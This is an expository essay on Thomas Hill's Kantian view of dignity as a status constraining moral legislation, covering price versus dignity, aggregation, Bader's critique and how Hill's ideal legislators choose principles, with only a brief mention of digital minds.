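# Thomas Hill on Dignity as a Constraint on Moral Legislation, and What It Implies for Digital Minds

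## Kant on price, dignity and the kingdom of ends

Dignity, in moral philosophy, is a worth or standing that persons have and mere things lack. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant described it as a worth above all price, with no equivalent, and ascribed it to every rational being capable of giving itself moral laws. Thomas E. Hill Jr. (1937–2026) worked on this idea for much of his career. The UCLA Department of Philosophy remembered him as a leading interpreter of Kant in its *In Memoriam* (2026). His works listed by the UNC Department of Philosophy, where he taught from 1984, include the essay "Humanity as an End in Itself" (1980) and a presidential address on "Human Dignity and Tragic Choices" (2016). Hill thought dignity governs how people may reason about one another, rather than being an amount of value they should increase. He approached hard cases by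 asking which principles an ideal community of lawmakers would adopt for everyone.

That project raises two questions. The first is whether dignity is a very great value or a standing that limits what people may do in pursuit of value. The second is what lawmakers who respect dignity may permit when every rule open to them leaves somebody worse off. If there are ever digital minds, meaning minds that run on computer hardware and have experiences, interests or rational agency, the second question will include whether such lawmakers could accept limited losses for human beings so that digital minds might benefit. Hill seems to have left no answer to that in print, and anyone who wants to work one out from his writings has to begin with the parts of Kant he built on.

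### The Categorical Imperative and the formula of humanity

Kant held that moral requirements bind people whatever they want. A hypothetical imperative applies only to someone who has a particular aim, as in "do not lie if you want to keep your good name." A categorical imperative has no such condition, so one ought not to lie even where lying would bring no disgrace. Kant thought there was fundamentally only one command of this kind, the Categorical Imperative: act only on a maxim, or personal rule of action, that you could also will as a law for everyone. In one of his examples, a man short of money borrows some by promising to repay it, knowing that he never will. He could not will his maxim as a law for everyone, because if everyone in difficulties did the same, nobody would believe such promises and he could no longer get money by making one.

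A comfortable man's maxim of never helping anybody also fails, but in a different way. He can conceive of a world where everyone lives like that, and Kant grants that the human race could get along in it. But the man cannot will such a world, because he will sometimes need help himself. Kant connected the borrower's kind of failure with strict duties and the comfortable man's kind with wide duties, which he also called meritorious.

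Kant then restated the Categorical Imperative in several formulas, which he insisted all expressed the same law. The most famous is the formula of humanity. He reasoned that a command that binds unconditionally needs a basis whose worth is unconditional too. The objects people desire cannot be that basis, since they would be worth nothing if nobody wanted them, but rational beings can. Each person necessarily regards his own existence as an end in itself, and every other rational being does so on the same rational ground, so the ground holds for all of them. (Kant marked the claim about other rational beings as a postulate and put off its defence to the last part of the book.) The formula therefore requires treating humanity, in oneself or anyone else, always also as an end and "never merely as means". "Humanity" here means rational nature, the capacity to set ends and reason about them,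 rather than the human species, and Kant extended the point to "every rational being".

Kant allows us to use people as means, but not merely as means. A householder who hires a plumber to fix a leak uses her as a means but does not wrong her, because she has taken the job for her own reasons. Kant objects to a lying promise because the person deceived cannot share the end of the person making it. If the householder promises to pay on Friday with no intention of paying, the plumber cannot share his end of getting the work for nothing.

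Two further remarks in the *Groundwork* suggest different answers to whether humanity is something to promote. Kant wrote that we must think of rational nature "not as an end to be effected but as a self-sufficient end", something never to act against (4:437 in the Prussian Academy edition). But he also said that full agreement with the formula of humanity requires helping others, by making their ends our own as far as possible (4:430). Readers can find either a limit on everyone's conduct or a reason to do good, perhaps as much as one can, depending on which remark they stress. The limit has the better support, since Kant classed the duty not to deceive or coerce as owed and the duty to help as meritorious. But this ranking is of little use in deciding between two people who both need help when only one can get it.

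### The kingdom of ends

Kant's idea of a law that each person gives to himself led him to the idea of a kingdom (or "realm") of ends, which he called a systematic combination of rational beings through common laws. He arrived at it by setting aside the personal differences between rational beings and the content of their private ends. Members of the kingdom make its laws and are subject to them. The kingdom may also have a supreme head, who makes laws without being subject to anyone else's will, but only a being with no needs and unlimited power could hold that position. Duty applies to all the members "in equal measure".

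The kingdom of ends is roughly like a house whose members share one bathroom. Suppose one of them leaves for work at six and wants a rule that early risers go first. To act as a member of such a kingdom, she has to propose it as a rule for the whole house, one she would still accept if her shifts changed and she became the late riser. She both makes the rule and is bound by it. The comparison is rough because housemates normally bargain for their own convenience, whereas Kant's lawmakers set aside their private purposes. It is then hard to explain how they can choose anything definite, and much of Hill's work addresses this problem.

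Kant admitted that the kingdom is "only an ideal". Someone who follows its laws scrupulously cannot count on others to do the same, or on nature to reward him. But Kant held that the command to act as a lawmaking member still applies.

### Price, dignity and what has no equivalent

Kant wrote at 4:434 that everything in the kingdom of ends has either a price or a dignity. Something with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, while something with dignity is above all price and "admits of no equivalent". He said that whatever answers to general human inclinations and needs, such as skill and diligence in work, has a market price. Whatever pleases taste without serving a need, such as wit and a lively imagination, has an "affective price". Keeping promises and being benevolent on principle have a worth above any price, which does not depend on their results. Morality has dignity, and so does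 humanity insofar as it is capable of morality. Kant thought that bringing this worth "into computation or comparison" with any price would be an assault on its holiness.

An essay in *Human Dignity and Bioethics*, a volume from the President's Council on Bioethics, suggests that Kant was writing against Thomas Hobbes, who had equated a man's dignity with his value to the commonwealth. Value to the commonwealth can rise and fall, and a more useful citizen can make up for the loss of a less useful one, but Kant's definition of dignity excludes both possibilities.

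The definition of dignity plainly rules out exchanging a person for something with a price. A mine owner may not decide that copper is worth the lives of a few workers, however much copper there is.

The distinction between price and dignity settles less when there are persons on both sides of a choice. Suppose an ambulance crew can reach either one casualty on the north road or two on the south road, but not all three. One might argue that each person has the same incomparable worth, so two such worths outweigh one. Or one might take "no equivalent" strictly, to mean that nothing can replace a person, not even another person, so the survival of two does not make up for the death of the third. Kant's wording fits the strict reading somewhat better, since at 4:436 he calls dignity an "incomparable worth" with no mention of price. Yet even the strict reading does not settle which way the crew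 should drive. It rules out going south on the ground that saving two makes up for losing one, but leaves open whether there is a better reason to go south.

The distinction between price and dignity has another gap, which is less often noticed. Most of what people lose to one another is money, time and comfort rather than life or liberty, and in Kant's scheme all three have a price. A tax that moves income from one citizen to another therefore exchanges one priced thing for another. The tax may be unjust, but the distinction alone is not enough to show that it is.

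### Adding up gains and losses

When there are persons on both sides of a choice, the usual way to decide is to count. Aggregation means adding up gains and losses across individuals to decide what to do. Welfare maximization is the stronger doctrine that one should always choose the option with the greatest total well-being.

Suppose a single number can express how well a person's life goes, and three villagers, Ann, Ben and Cara, are each at 6, for a total of 18. A new road past Ann's house would lower her to 1 and raise Ben and Cara to 10 each, for a total of 21. A welfare maximizer, who looks only at the total, builds the road. If the road leaves Ann at *a* and the other two at *b* each, the maximizer builds it whenever *a* + 2*b* is greater than 18. This sets no minimum for *a*, so Ann can fall to 0 as long as Ben and Cara each end up above 9. Small gains can also outweigh Ann's loss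 of 5 if enough people receive them, such as gains of 0.01 each to 501 people.

A person can accept aggregation without accepting maximization. The ambulance crew might go south because two is more than one and still hold that some questions, such as whether to kill a healthy passer-by for his organs, should not be decided by totals.

We can't tell from the sum alone whether the maximizer violates Ann's dignity. The figure 1 might stand for traffic noise and a lost orchard, or it might stand for forced labour on the road. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but only the forced labour plainly uses Ann merely as a means. A Kantian therefore needs to know more than the numbers, which a maximizer considers sufficient.

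### Dignity as lawgiving

If dignity were an amount of something, a maximizer could try to include it in his calculations by giving it an enormous weight. Whether that makes sense depends partly on what dignity rests on, and Kant's readers disagree about this. *Kant on the Ground of Human Dignity* (Kumar 2021) surveys their positions. Christine Korsgaard and Allen Wood ground dignity in the capacity to set ends, while Henry Allison, Jens Timmermann and Barbara Herman ground it in the capacity for morality. Paul Guyer grounds it in freedom. Richard Dean holds that only people who have a good will have dignity, which is hard to reconcile with Kant's demand for respect even towards the vicious. Oliver Sensen thinks human beings have dignity because the moral law demands respect for them, not because of any feature they have. Kumar thinks each of these views leaves some of Kant's statements unexplained,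 and that dignity rests on the moral law and the human constitution together.

Bader, in *The dignity of humanity*, goes further and denies that humanity's importance is a matter of value. On his account, humanity has a status, which consists in making someone a member of the domain over which maxims have to be universalisable. Membership is not a quantity, so a maximizer has nothing to add up. Kant's vocabulary is a difficulty for this reading, because he speaks of "absolute worth" and "inner worth" and not only of standing. Bader has to treat those terms as ways of talking about status.

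Von der Pfordten (2009), in *On the Dignity of Man in Kant*, argues that the *Groundwork* explains dignity as self-legislation in the kingdom of ends, not through the formula of humanity. People commonly attach dignity to that formula, so that to violate someone's dignity is to use him as a mere means. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has long held something close to this, that making a person a mere object of the state contradicts human dignity. But when Kant introduces the formula, at 4:428 and 4:429, he writes of ends in themselves and absolute worth. His substantial treatment of dignity comes with the kingdom of ends, at 4:434 to 4:440. He says at 4:436 that autonomy is the ground of dignity, and at 4:440 that the dignity of humanity consists in the "capacity for universal legislation", provided that the lawmaker is also subject to the law. On von der Pfordten's account, Kant explained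 dignity as being an end in oneself only later, in the *Doctrine of Virtue*.

Kant does not cleanly separate dignity from the formula of humanity. At 4:435 he assigns dignity to the condition that makes something an end in itself, and he regarded the formulas as one law. So von der Pfordten has shown where the emphasis falls in the *Groundwork*, but not that the formula of humanity has nothing to do with dignity. His notes appear to list Hill among the many who connect the two.

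Still, the emphasis matters for a reading like Hill's, which places dignity among lawmakers. Someone who starts from the formula of humanity will ask whether the village is using Ann when it builds the road. If it only builds past her house and never needed her for anything, the answer may well be no, and the inquiry stops with Ann at 1. Someone who starts from lawgiving has to ask more, because Ann then helps make whatever rule the village follows about roads, on the same footing as Ben and Cara. The village owes her a rule that she too could give as a law for everyone, including whoever happens to live where the road will go.

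## Hill's account of dignity as a rule for deliberation

Hill published his reading of Kant's formula of humanity in the 1980 essay "Humanity as an End in Itself", reprinted as the second chapter of *Dignity and practical reason in Kant's moral theory* (1992). He thought Kant's ethics rests on a conception of rational agency that leads to one basic moral fact, that every rational agent has an absolute and incomparable worth. Great Thinkers' *Dignity and Practical Reason in Kant's Moral Theory*, a review of the 1992 book, treats that claim as the focus of his whole interpretation. Hill found the most theoretical power in two of Kant's formulas, the kingdom of ends and the formula of humanity, which he also called the "dignity principle". According to Great Thinkers, he gave less emphasis to the formula of universal law.

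### What humanity is, and how to value it

*Respect for Humanity*, Hill's 1994 Tanner Lectures at Stanford, describes "humanity" as a set of capacities and dispositions. People can remember, look ahead, use language and reflect on their desires. Because they know that desires conflict, they can form settled plans and take the steps those plans need. They can also hold themselves to principles. Hill also included a minimum capacity for reciprocity, which is the ability to recognize other people's moral standing and be moved by it. Someone who could plan brilliantly but could never see why other people's interests should restrain him would lack part of humanity in this sense.

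Hill kept the threshold low because he wanted virtually every functioning adult to meet it. A person does not need a developed conscience, and perhaps does not even need to be able to see everyone as an equal, as long as he can see that others count for a good deal. Hill thought that in practice we should presume that people meet the threshold until somebody proves otherwise.

The lectures describe the dignity of humanity as an "unconditional and nonquantitative value". It is unconditional because it does not vary with rank, talent, achievement or even moral goodness, so a burglar has it as fully as a surgeon. "Nonquantitative" fits Kant's remark that dignity has no equivalent. If dignity has no quantity, one person cannot have more of it than another, and nobody can aim to increase the total amount of it.

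Hill thought the requirement to treat humanity as an end fundamentally governs attitudes and policies rather than picking out particular acts. He began the lectures with people who have received charity and won their legal rights but still feel that they "get no respect". Suppose a clerk in a benefits office pays a claimant everything he is due but makes it plain that she thinks he is beneath her. A larger payment would not make up for her disrespect.

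Hill declined to endorse an argument that would make quantity matter again. The argument starts from his own idea that persons are the source of all human values, in that things become valuable because people, on reasonable reflection, value them. It concludes that if we respect persons as valuers, we should supply them as far as possible with whatever they value, which would soon lead to adding up satisfied preferences. In a note to the lectures, Hill said that there was something in this line of thought but that it had too many gaps. One gap is the step from respecting people as valuers to giving them what they value. A juror can respect a defendant as someone who thinks and values for himself and still have no reason to give him the acquittal he wants.

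### Why two persons are not worth twice one

The fullest statement of the case against quantity is in *The Importance of Moral Rules and Principles* (Hill 2007), Hill's 2006 Lindley Lecture at the University of Kansas. The argument takes up only a few sentences but has several steps.

Hill starts from the claim that valuing humanity properly includes accepting that persons have a basic worth that cannot be traded off. He contrasts persons with commodities. A merchant who loses one sack of rice and gains two has come out ahead. If persons do not have the kind of worth that commodities have, there is no unit in which to count them.

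Hill then grants that even an agent who respects everyone must often make hard choices in which somebody loses. The agent needs a reason for such a choice, but Hill says the justification cannot be that persons are commensurable, so that "fundamentally two are worth twice as much as one" and a hundred are worth ten times as much as ten.

The justification therefore has to come from elsewhere, and Hill finds it in principles that rational lawmakers could endorse while properly valuing humanity in themselves and everyone else. On his account, a practice is permissible only if it is in principle justifiable to all the people it affects.

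This still allows the ambulance crew to drive south to the two casualties, provided they have some other reason. They might follow a policy of going where they can reach more people, and defend it to all three casualties on the ground that none of them knew beforehand which road he would be on. If each was equally likely to be any of the three, that policy gave him two chances in three of rescue, while a policy of tossing a coin would have given him one in two. This defence counts people, but it does so in order to give each of them a better chance, and it never says what anybody is worth. A different crew might toss the coin, on the ground that each casualty has an equal claim to be reached. The ban on commensurability is compatible with either policy. (Hill does not discuss such a case in the lecture, and these defences are only illustrations of the room he leaves.)

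Hill denies that numbers of persons matter "fundamentally", at the most basic level, where the question is what persons are worth. He does not deny that numbers could matter under a principle with some other basis. He explains how that might work earlier in the lecture, where he compares giving the reason for an act with giving the cause of a fire. An investigator may name a dropped match or the dry weather as the cause, depending on what the listener already knows, but either answer is one piece of a longer explanation that includes causal laws. In the same way, "she needs help" is a reason because it belongs to a longer justification that ends in general principles.

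So a driver who justifies her choice of road by saying "there are two of them down there" may or may not be making the mistake Hill describes. She is making it if her reason is that two persons have twice the value of one, but not if her reason is the policy she could defend to all three casualties.

Hill thought the reason for a decision matters even when the ambulance ends up in the same place, because much of the moral quality of an act lies in the values the agent puts into practice by choosing it. In his view, our acts affect the future and also treat people well or badly now. The reason can also change what a dispatcher decides. Suppose a district has one ambulance, and fewer people live along the north road than along the south. A dispatcher who adds up the worth of persons may send it south every time two calls clash, and be satisfied as long as the total number of rescues stays high.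 A dispatcher who has to justify the arrangement to the northern households must also ask whether they could accept a rule under which they almost never come first, and whether something else, such as a second vehicle at weekends, would make it easier to accept.

The ban has more force when the only argument for an act is arithmetic. If someone proposes to kill a healthy man and give his organs to two patients, and can say only that two are worth more than one, Hill's argument leaves the proposal without support. He added in the Lindley Lecture that a person's status limits what others may do to her even when their purpose is to improve how third parties are treated. How firm this limit is depends on which exceptions the lawmakers would allow, and Hill doubted that Kant had adequate grounds for always putting the duty not to mistreat people ahead of the duty to help them.

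### The later revision: from motive to status

For years Hill described the members of the kingdom of ends as lawmakers who share a commitment to human dignity. In *The Kingdom of Ends as an Ideal and a Constraint*, he withdrew that description with the words "Mistakenly, I now think" and a reference to work he had published in 2016, then gave a different account of what motivates the lawmakers. He quoted no critic and reported no change in his practical conclusions.

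The new account depends on distinguishing humanity from dignity, which readers of Kant often conflate. Humanity is a complex property that people have, the set of capacities described above, while dignity is a status, like being a judge. The lawmakers' reasons come from their commitment to humanity as an end in itself and from their being subject to the universal principles they make together. Deliberating on that basis, they arrive at mid-level principles, which are substantive rules such as a ban on deception. The status of human dignity consists of those principles and the overarching command to follow them.

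Hill drew on the older use of "dignity" for high office. The dignity of a supreme court judge consists entirely of norms about how others should treat her, how she should treat them, and how she should behave to be worthy of her position.

The comparison also suggests why the earlier description was a mistake. Suppose a convention meets to design a new court. Its members can be guided by concern for fairness and for the people who will stand trial, but not by the dignity of the judges, which doesn't exist until they have written the rules. Similarly, if dignity consists of the principles that the lawmakers choose, they can't consult it while they are choosing. They need some other reason to choose, and humanity as an end in itself provides it.

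Hill noted that any theory based on hypothetical agreement has this need. John Rawls, who supervised his doctorate, imagined parties who choose principles of justice out of a self-regarding desire for goods such as income, liberties and the social basis of self-respect. Hill's lawmakers instead care about humanity in everyone. In his view, their choices also depend on their being rational and autonomous, and on the society they are making laws for, whose members are often weak-willed and sometimes rebellious.

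The revision is smaller than the word "mistakenly" may suggest. In the Lindley Lecture, Hill had already called being human a status that everyone must always respect, and had treated the ban on trade-offs as part of valuing humanity properly. The ban therefore still holds. Nobody can add up the worth of humanity, and the crew may not reason that two persons are worth twice as much as one.

In ordinary life, someone can object to a policy by saying that it violates people's dignity, and Hill still wanted dignity to be a focal point for that kind of practical deliberation. But lawmakers who are deciding which principles to adopt cannot use that claim as a premise. For example, a lawmaker who opposes a rule allowing employers to read their workers' private letters has to explain what is wrong with the rule for people who have plans, confidences and judgment of their own. If her explanation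 convinces the other lawmakers, protection from such snooping becomes part of what dignity is.

If dignity is a status, it can also cover human beings who lack the rational capacities that chiefly explain why the status exists. If it were simply the value of those capacities, these people would seem to lack dignity. Hill wrote that the capacities explain why we attribute dignity to rationally competent human beings "and ultimately to all human beings". He thought there were arguably good reasons to include people with severe cognitive impairments, who would have the protections without the obligations.

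The drawback is that the whole argument now depends on the commitment to humanity as an end in itself. The Kantian consequentialist David Cummiskey takes this commitment to be a reason to produce as much good for rational beings as possible. Anyone who agrees with him can accept everything Hill says about dignity as a status and still expect the lawmakers to choose different principles.

### A status that nobody earns or loses

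Hill's comparison with judges has a limit, because people become judges by appointment and can lose the office by resigning or being dismissed. Hill held that people have the moral status of human beings from birth, if not sooner, without doing anything to deserve it, and that they cannot resign from it. When we say that a man has thrown away his dignity by behaving crudely, we are speaking metaphorically and mean that he has acted in a way unworthy of a status he still has.

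Hill allowed that people can lose particular rights. A court that convicts a man of fraud may bar him from running a company and perhaps imprison him, but it may not have him tortured, and the guards may not treat him with complete contempt. Similarly, Hill argued that if everyone respected universal human rights, autocrats would lose the privileges that local laws now give them, but they would keep their protection against murder and torture and have it everywhere.

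Much of the resistance to this idea comes from confusing two kinds of respect. Hill pointed out in the Tanner Lectures that people earn respect for their merits and can lose it. We may stop admiring a pianist who no longer practises, or a politician who takes bribes. Respect for someone as a human being does not depend on merit, and we can have it while thinking very badly of what he has done. It also applies to oneself. A guilty person who grovels before others denies his equal status, and he ought to reform instead.

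Some of what Kant wrote seems to conflict with this reading. *‘True dignity’ and ‘respect-worthiness’* lists Hill among the many Kantians who think people have dignity because they are capable of morality, whether or not they obey the moral law. Kant's remark about humanity's capacity for morality supports them, but a few pages later he ascribes dignity to a person insofar as he fulfils all his duties, which seems to exclude nearly everyone. Hill's distinction between having a status and being worthy of it offers one way to reconcile the passages, if the later one describes a person who lives up to the status everyone has. It would be hard to prove that Kant had this distinction in mind. That matters less for Hill than it would for a historian, because he presented his late account as a theory inspired by Kant and allowed that it might depart from the texts.

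### What dignity asks for beyond prohibitions

People usually appeal to dignity to stop something, and Hill thought we most urgently need to prohibit the worst violations, such as slavery and torture. He also thought that full respect for dignity includes ideals, by which he meant high standards that are good to strive for but that nobody can be faulted for not fully reaching. Here he was following Kant's remark that our conduct should harmonize with humanity as an end, not merely avoid conflicting with it.

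Reform is the ideal closest to the prohibitions. Hill thought everyone has some responsibility to support changes that would prevent violations of dignity, such as reforms of institutions that debase people, and he admired those who make this their life's work. Other ideals are unrelated to preventing wrongs. For example, he thought people who value humanity will want to develop their minds beyond what survival and duty require, and will want others to have the chance to do the same.

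Hill included good manners too. Someone who never interferes with his neighbours but refuses to greet them still falls short, because handshakes, funerals and formal dinners give people ways to show respect openly. A matching ideal is to keep one's own dignity under pressure. Hill mentioned slaves and prisoners who remained confident of their worth despite all their oppressors did to persuade them otherwise.

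Hill's last ideal is to live at times as one would in a better world. For example, a board member may resign in protest at a bad policy even though she knows no one else will. Hill stipulates that she has no duty to resign, since her resignation will almost certainly change nothing. He still admires her for hoping that others would join her and for being willing to sacrifice something to act on that hope. A maximizer could approve only if her small chance of making a difference, together with any other good effects, outweighed what she gives up.

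None of these ideals sets how far a person must pursue it. Hill used Albert Schweitzer to show that nobody can pursue every ideal to the maximum. Because Schweitzer spent his life treating poor patients in Africa, he could not perfect his gifts for music and philosophy to the same degree. Kant's duties to help others and to develop one's talents require people to adopt certain ends but do not set how much they must do for them, so the positive side of dignity does not lead directly back to adding up value.

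### Can a status made of principles justify them?

Suppose someone asks why torture is wrong and hears that it violates human dignity. She then asks what dignity is and hears that it is a status made up of principles, including the principle against torture. She might fairly complain that this explanation is circular. A beginner at chess could make the same complaint if he asked why a bishop may not move straight ahead and heard only that this is what being a bishop means.

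Hill accepts the premise of this complaint. He says that dignity is not a metaphysical ground for the norms we associate with it, and that it gets both its content and its support from the theory it belongs to. On his account, the argument against torture has to start with the requirement to treat humanity as an end in itself, which he says is not the same as the claim that human beings have dignity. Torture attacks a person's ability to think and choose, so lawmakers who value that ability in everyone have a reason to forbid it. The argument is not circular, because the prohibition is derived from the requirement to treat humanity as an end and only then becomes part of human dignity.

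If this is right, dignity can still be a useful status without being a foundation. When a clerk tells a noisy visitor "that's the judge", she conveys a whole set of expectations without having to explain why courts have judges. The word "dignity" can do the same for the principles that protect people. It also reminds us that these principles belong together, so someone who has lost one protection has not lost the others.

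It is harder to explain why anyone should regard humanity as an end in itself. Hill sketches an argument in which he asks reasonable people to acknowledge the special value they place on their own humanity, and then to recognize that they have a rational interest in living with others under common principles. Both steps need more defence than he gives them there. A person may prize his own ability to run his life but feel no such concern for a stranger's, and an interest in common principles might lead him to bargain for ones that favour him. In the Lindley Lecture, Hill acknowledged that we stipulate the values connected with dignity when we reason within the Kantian framework, and that people may challenge and defend them in other contexts.

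Hill's reply answers the charge of circularity, but it gives him little to say to someone who rejects his starting point. A maximizer can ask him to prove that two persons are not worth twice as much as one, and Hill assumes this within his framework. That doesn't make the assumption arbitrary. The maximizer also starts from an unproved assumption, that one person's gain can make up for another's loss.

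### Bader's argument that dignity is not a value

Bader agrees with Hill that dignity is a status but denies that humanity has a value at all. He tries to supply some of the missing argument from within Kant's own theory of value.

Bader reads "absolute worth" as a term for status, partly because Kant's statements would otherwise contradict each other. Kant says that only a good will is good without qualification. He also says that humanity has absolute worth, and many people clearly have humanity without having a good will. If "absolute worth" meant unconditional goodness, these three claims could not all be true. Dean, in *Glasgow's Conception of Kantian Humanity*, gives a reason to doubt Bader's reading. Kant uses the same German word, *Wert*, for the worth of a good will and the worth of an end in itself, and he describes both as unconditional, so his vocabulary does not indicate that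 he means two different things.

Bader also makes an argument about trade-offs that bears directly on Hill. Values, he says, can be compared with one another. If we made the value of a person infinite, or incomparable with the value of things, that would rule out exchanging a person for money, but not exchanging one person for two, because dignity would still seem to be comparable with itself. We would then have reason to minimize violations of dignity, even by committing some. For example, a man could deceive one neighbour to prevent five other deceptions. Bader quotes Robert Nozick's remark that if Kant had held such a view, he would have told us to minimize the use of humanity simply as a means. Kant instead wrote that each of us must never use it that way.

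Hill reaches the same practical conclusion but still speaks of the "special value" of humanity, so the argument seems to apply to him. His best defence is that not every value is something to produce. In his discussion of ideals, Hill observes that we can find a landscape or a work of art worthy of attention without thinking that there ought to be as many of them as possible. We may be able to value humanity in the same way.

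Bader anticipates this kind of reply and thinks it fails for another reason. Even if some values call for respect and others for promotion, he argues, no single value can call for both. We respect things that already exist, such as persons, and promote states of affairs that do not yet exist, such as someone's recovery from illness. Yet Kant derives both kinds of duty from a single principle, and Hill likewise says that valuing humanity gives us strong reasons not to mistreat people and some reason to promote their happiness.

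Hill could answer that respect and promotion have different objects. A nurse promotes her patient's recovery because she respects him, but she does not have to promote the patient himself. This answer seems to give Hill what he needs, although he would have to concede to Bader that humanity is not something anyone brings about. They would then disagree mainly about whether to call humanity, as a basis for duties, a value.

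Bader and Hill differ more over where dignity belongs in the order of explanation. For Bader it comes early, because it settles whose ability to act on the same maxim an agent has to consider. For Hill it comes last, after the lawmakers have chosen their principles. Bader's order has the advantage that dignity can help explain why persons have claims on one another, a role that humanity has in Hill's late account. But Bader's order gives less guidance once everyone involved has dignity. The crew may know that all three casualties have the same standing and still not know which rule for ambulances to follow, whereas on Hill's account the lawmakers have to choose one.

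## How Hill's legislators choose moral principles

In *The kingdom of ends*, Hill (1972) regretted that British and American philosophers took so much interest in Kant's universal law formula and so little in his command to regard oneself as a lawmaking member of a kingdom of ends. Hill thought the kingdom of ends formula combined the main ideas of Kant's other formulas, could guide moral living, and improved on the universal law formula in important respects.

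The universal law formula can wrongly count against a policy because not everyone could follow it. Hill (2001), in *Hypothetical Consent in Kantian Constructivism*, imagines people whose policy is to drink a certain scarce wine on their birthdays. There is not enough for everyone to do the same, but if only a few people want to, the scarcity is no reason to condemn them. Hill also observed that the formula relies on what we can will as a law without specifying what would make it irrational to will something. The kingdom of ends is more specific because it describes the people who do the willing and what they care about.

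Hill called his approach a form of constructivism. A constructivist of his kind tests a moral principle by asking whether people reasoning in a suitable way would adopt it, rather than by trying to perceive a moral fact. *Virtue, Rules, and Justice*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of his 2012 collection, quotes him asking what constructivism would be like if it dealt with ethics as well as politics and drew on both Kant and Rawls.

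### Who the legislators are and what they care about

People usually justify their actions by appealing to mid-level principles, such as one against breaking promises. If someone then asks why those principles should govern us, or which exceptions they allow, we need a point of view from which to assess them. Hill's legislators are meant to supply it. His late description of them appears in *Kant's Concept of Dignity* (Kato and Schönrich 2020).

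The legislators are fully rational and stay focused on the question they are deciding. Like the members of Kant's kingdom, they are bound by the principles they make and set their private ends aside while they deliberate. For example, a landlord who considers evictions from their point of view is not allowed to favour a rule because he owns flats, but he can still take into account that people without a secure home find it hard to plan anything.

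Hill applied a similar test to Kant's political views. Kant apparently classed women as "passive citizens" without a vote. Hill replied that a constitution could include this provision only if enlightened women and men would accept it from a genderless point of view, and that they surely would not.

Hill's legislators set aside their private purposes, so they need some other basis for choosing principles. In the Lindley Lecture, Hill gave them several values that he thought rational for any human being, whatever her particular attachments. They have an interest in continuing to live, in having the freedom and opportunity to choose and pursue their own ends, and in avoiding severe pain and suffering. He added a more controversial interest in relating to other rational persons in ways that respect the rational capacities they share.

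Hill thought of these values as preferences that he presumed any rational person to have, not as moral convictions or concern for others. A legislator therefore wants to stay alive and out of pain for her own sake. She cares about everyone else's life and freedom because she is committed to humanity as an end in itself. She needs the preferences to know what respecting people involves, and the commitment to have a reason to want a rule that protects anyone but herself.

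The legislators in the kingdom of ends adopt a prohibition if and only if it is rationally necessary for them to will it, given what they know and value. They don't vote or bargain, and no police enforce their prohibitions. Their willing a prohibition is supposed to be enough to make it binding on the rest of us, who are only sometimes rational.

Hill's legislators are ideal, but they adjust their principles to the imperfect people those principles are for. Murphy points out in *Nonlegislative Justification* that a general ban on force would work well if everyone accepted it, but that in the actual world we need rules about when people may use force to defend themselves. He cites Hill's 1972 paper as an early acknowledgement of this problem among Kantians.

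Hill's legislators also have to think about what it would be like to teach the principles and rely on them. In the Lindley Lecture, Hill was interested in moral rules that a society supports through upbringing and public opinion, not only through law. Such rules help people coordinate and assure them that others will comply. They also cover conduct for which criminal law is too clumsy or oppressive to be useful. For instance, a friend's betrayal of a confidence may do serious harm, but few of us would want the police to investigate it.

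### From abstract principles to particular rules

Following Kant, Hill thought a full justification of moral principles would go through several stages. The legislators would start from the Categorical Imperative and general ideas such as ends, means and obligation. These might support some formal principles for any rational agents, "human or otherwise", who share certain essential features of moral agency. The legislators would then bring in facts about human life everywhere. People die, make mistakes and want to be happy, and they have what Kant called unsocial sociability, a need for one another's company combined with a tendency to resist it. The legislators would turn to particular circumstances only after that.

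The legislators must ignore different information at different stages. When they choose principles for everyone, they rely only on very general knowledge. When they choose rules for hospitals, they can use what people know about anaesthetics and tired surgeons, as long as they keep to the principles they have already adopted. Hill compared this with how Rawls applied his principles of justice first to a constitution, then to legislation and finally to judges' decisions. Hill expected the most abstract principles to be somewhat indeterminate and often open to exceptions, more so than Kant had suggested.

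### Three classes of mid-level principle

Hill thought some mid-level principles, such as the prohibitions of genocide, murder, slavery, torture and rape, arguably hold without exception, even in a world as bad as ours. For anyone who suspects that every principle has exceptions, he suggested adding the motive to the description, as in murder for profit or torture for amusement.

Hill called other principles inherent presumptions. We ought not to deceive, coerce or manipulate people, or deprive them of life, liberty, or the resources and self-respect they need to live as rational, autonomous persons. These principles directly reflect the special value of humanity, and in a perfect world nobody would have reason to break them. In our world there may be justified exceptions, such as a spy's lies or an attack on terrorists who are massacring civilians. Hill thought acting against a presumption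 is always regrettable in some respect, even when we must do it.

The remaining principles depend on empirical facts. Hill's main example is the rule against incest between consenting adults. The phrase "sexual intercourse between siblings" does not identify what is wrong with the act. If the rule is justified, the reasons come from psychology, for example from evidence that abandoning the taboo would cause lasting harm and interfere with children's moral development. Similarly, only people who know what arsenic does can see what is wrong with "putting arsenic in someone's coffee", whereas "taking someone's life" makes the main objection plain.

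A principle in this last class can be as strict as one in the first. Hill thought the legislators would arguably forbid incest without exception if many people are right about the harm that abandoning the taboo would do. He therefore sorted principles into the three classes partly by whether they have exceptions and partly by how many facts we need to see why they hold.

The line between the first two classes is also less clear than it looks. Hill described murder as the intentional taking of a human life and put the ban on murder among the exceptionless principles. But he put the principle against depriving people of life among the presumptions, and allowed that it may be right to kill terrorists during a massacre. These claims are consistent only if "murder" means something narrower than intentional killing. The legislators would then have to decide which killings count as murder before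 the exceptionless ban could guide anyone.

### Working through a ban on deception

Suppose a car dealer knows that a gearbox is about to fail, and wonders whether it would be wrong to tell a customer that it is sound. (The dealer is not Hill's example, but most of the reasoning is Hill's.) The dealer has to put the question in general terms, because the legislators choose principles rather than single acts. One possible principle would permit people to deceive others whenever this helps them get what they want. Another would forbid deception except in specified cases. In comparing them, the dealer has to ignore that he sells cars.

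The legislators' values give them strong reason to reject the permissive principle. If the customer believes the dealer, she will spend her savings on his purposes while thinking she is pursuing her own. He also fails to respect her as someone who can weigh the facts for herself. Hill remarked that Kant found it obvious that no rational person wants others to manipulate her with lies. A legislator wants protection from such manipulation for herself and, because she values humanity in everyone, must want it for the others too. If all their subjects were perfectly rational, the legislators could perhaps adopt a ban with no exceptions.

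The people Hill's legislators make rules for include murderers and people who are good at finding excuses. Unlike Kant, Hill thought the legislators could allow someone to lie to a murderer to save a friend. They would make this exception out of the same concern for humanity that led them to ban lying.

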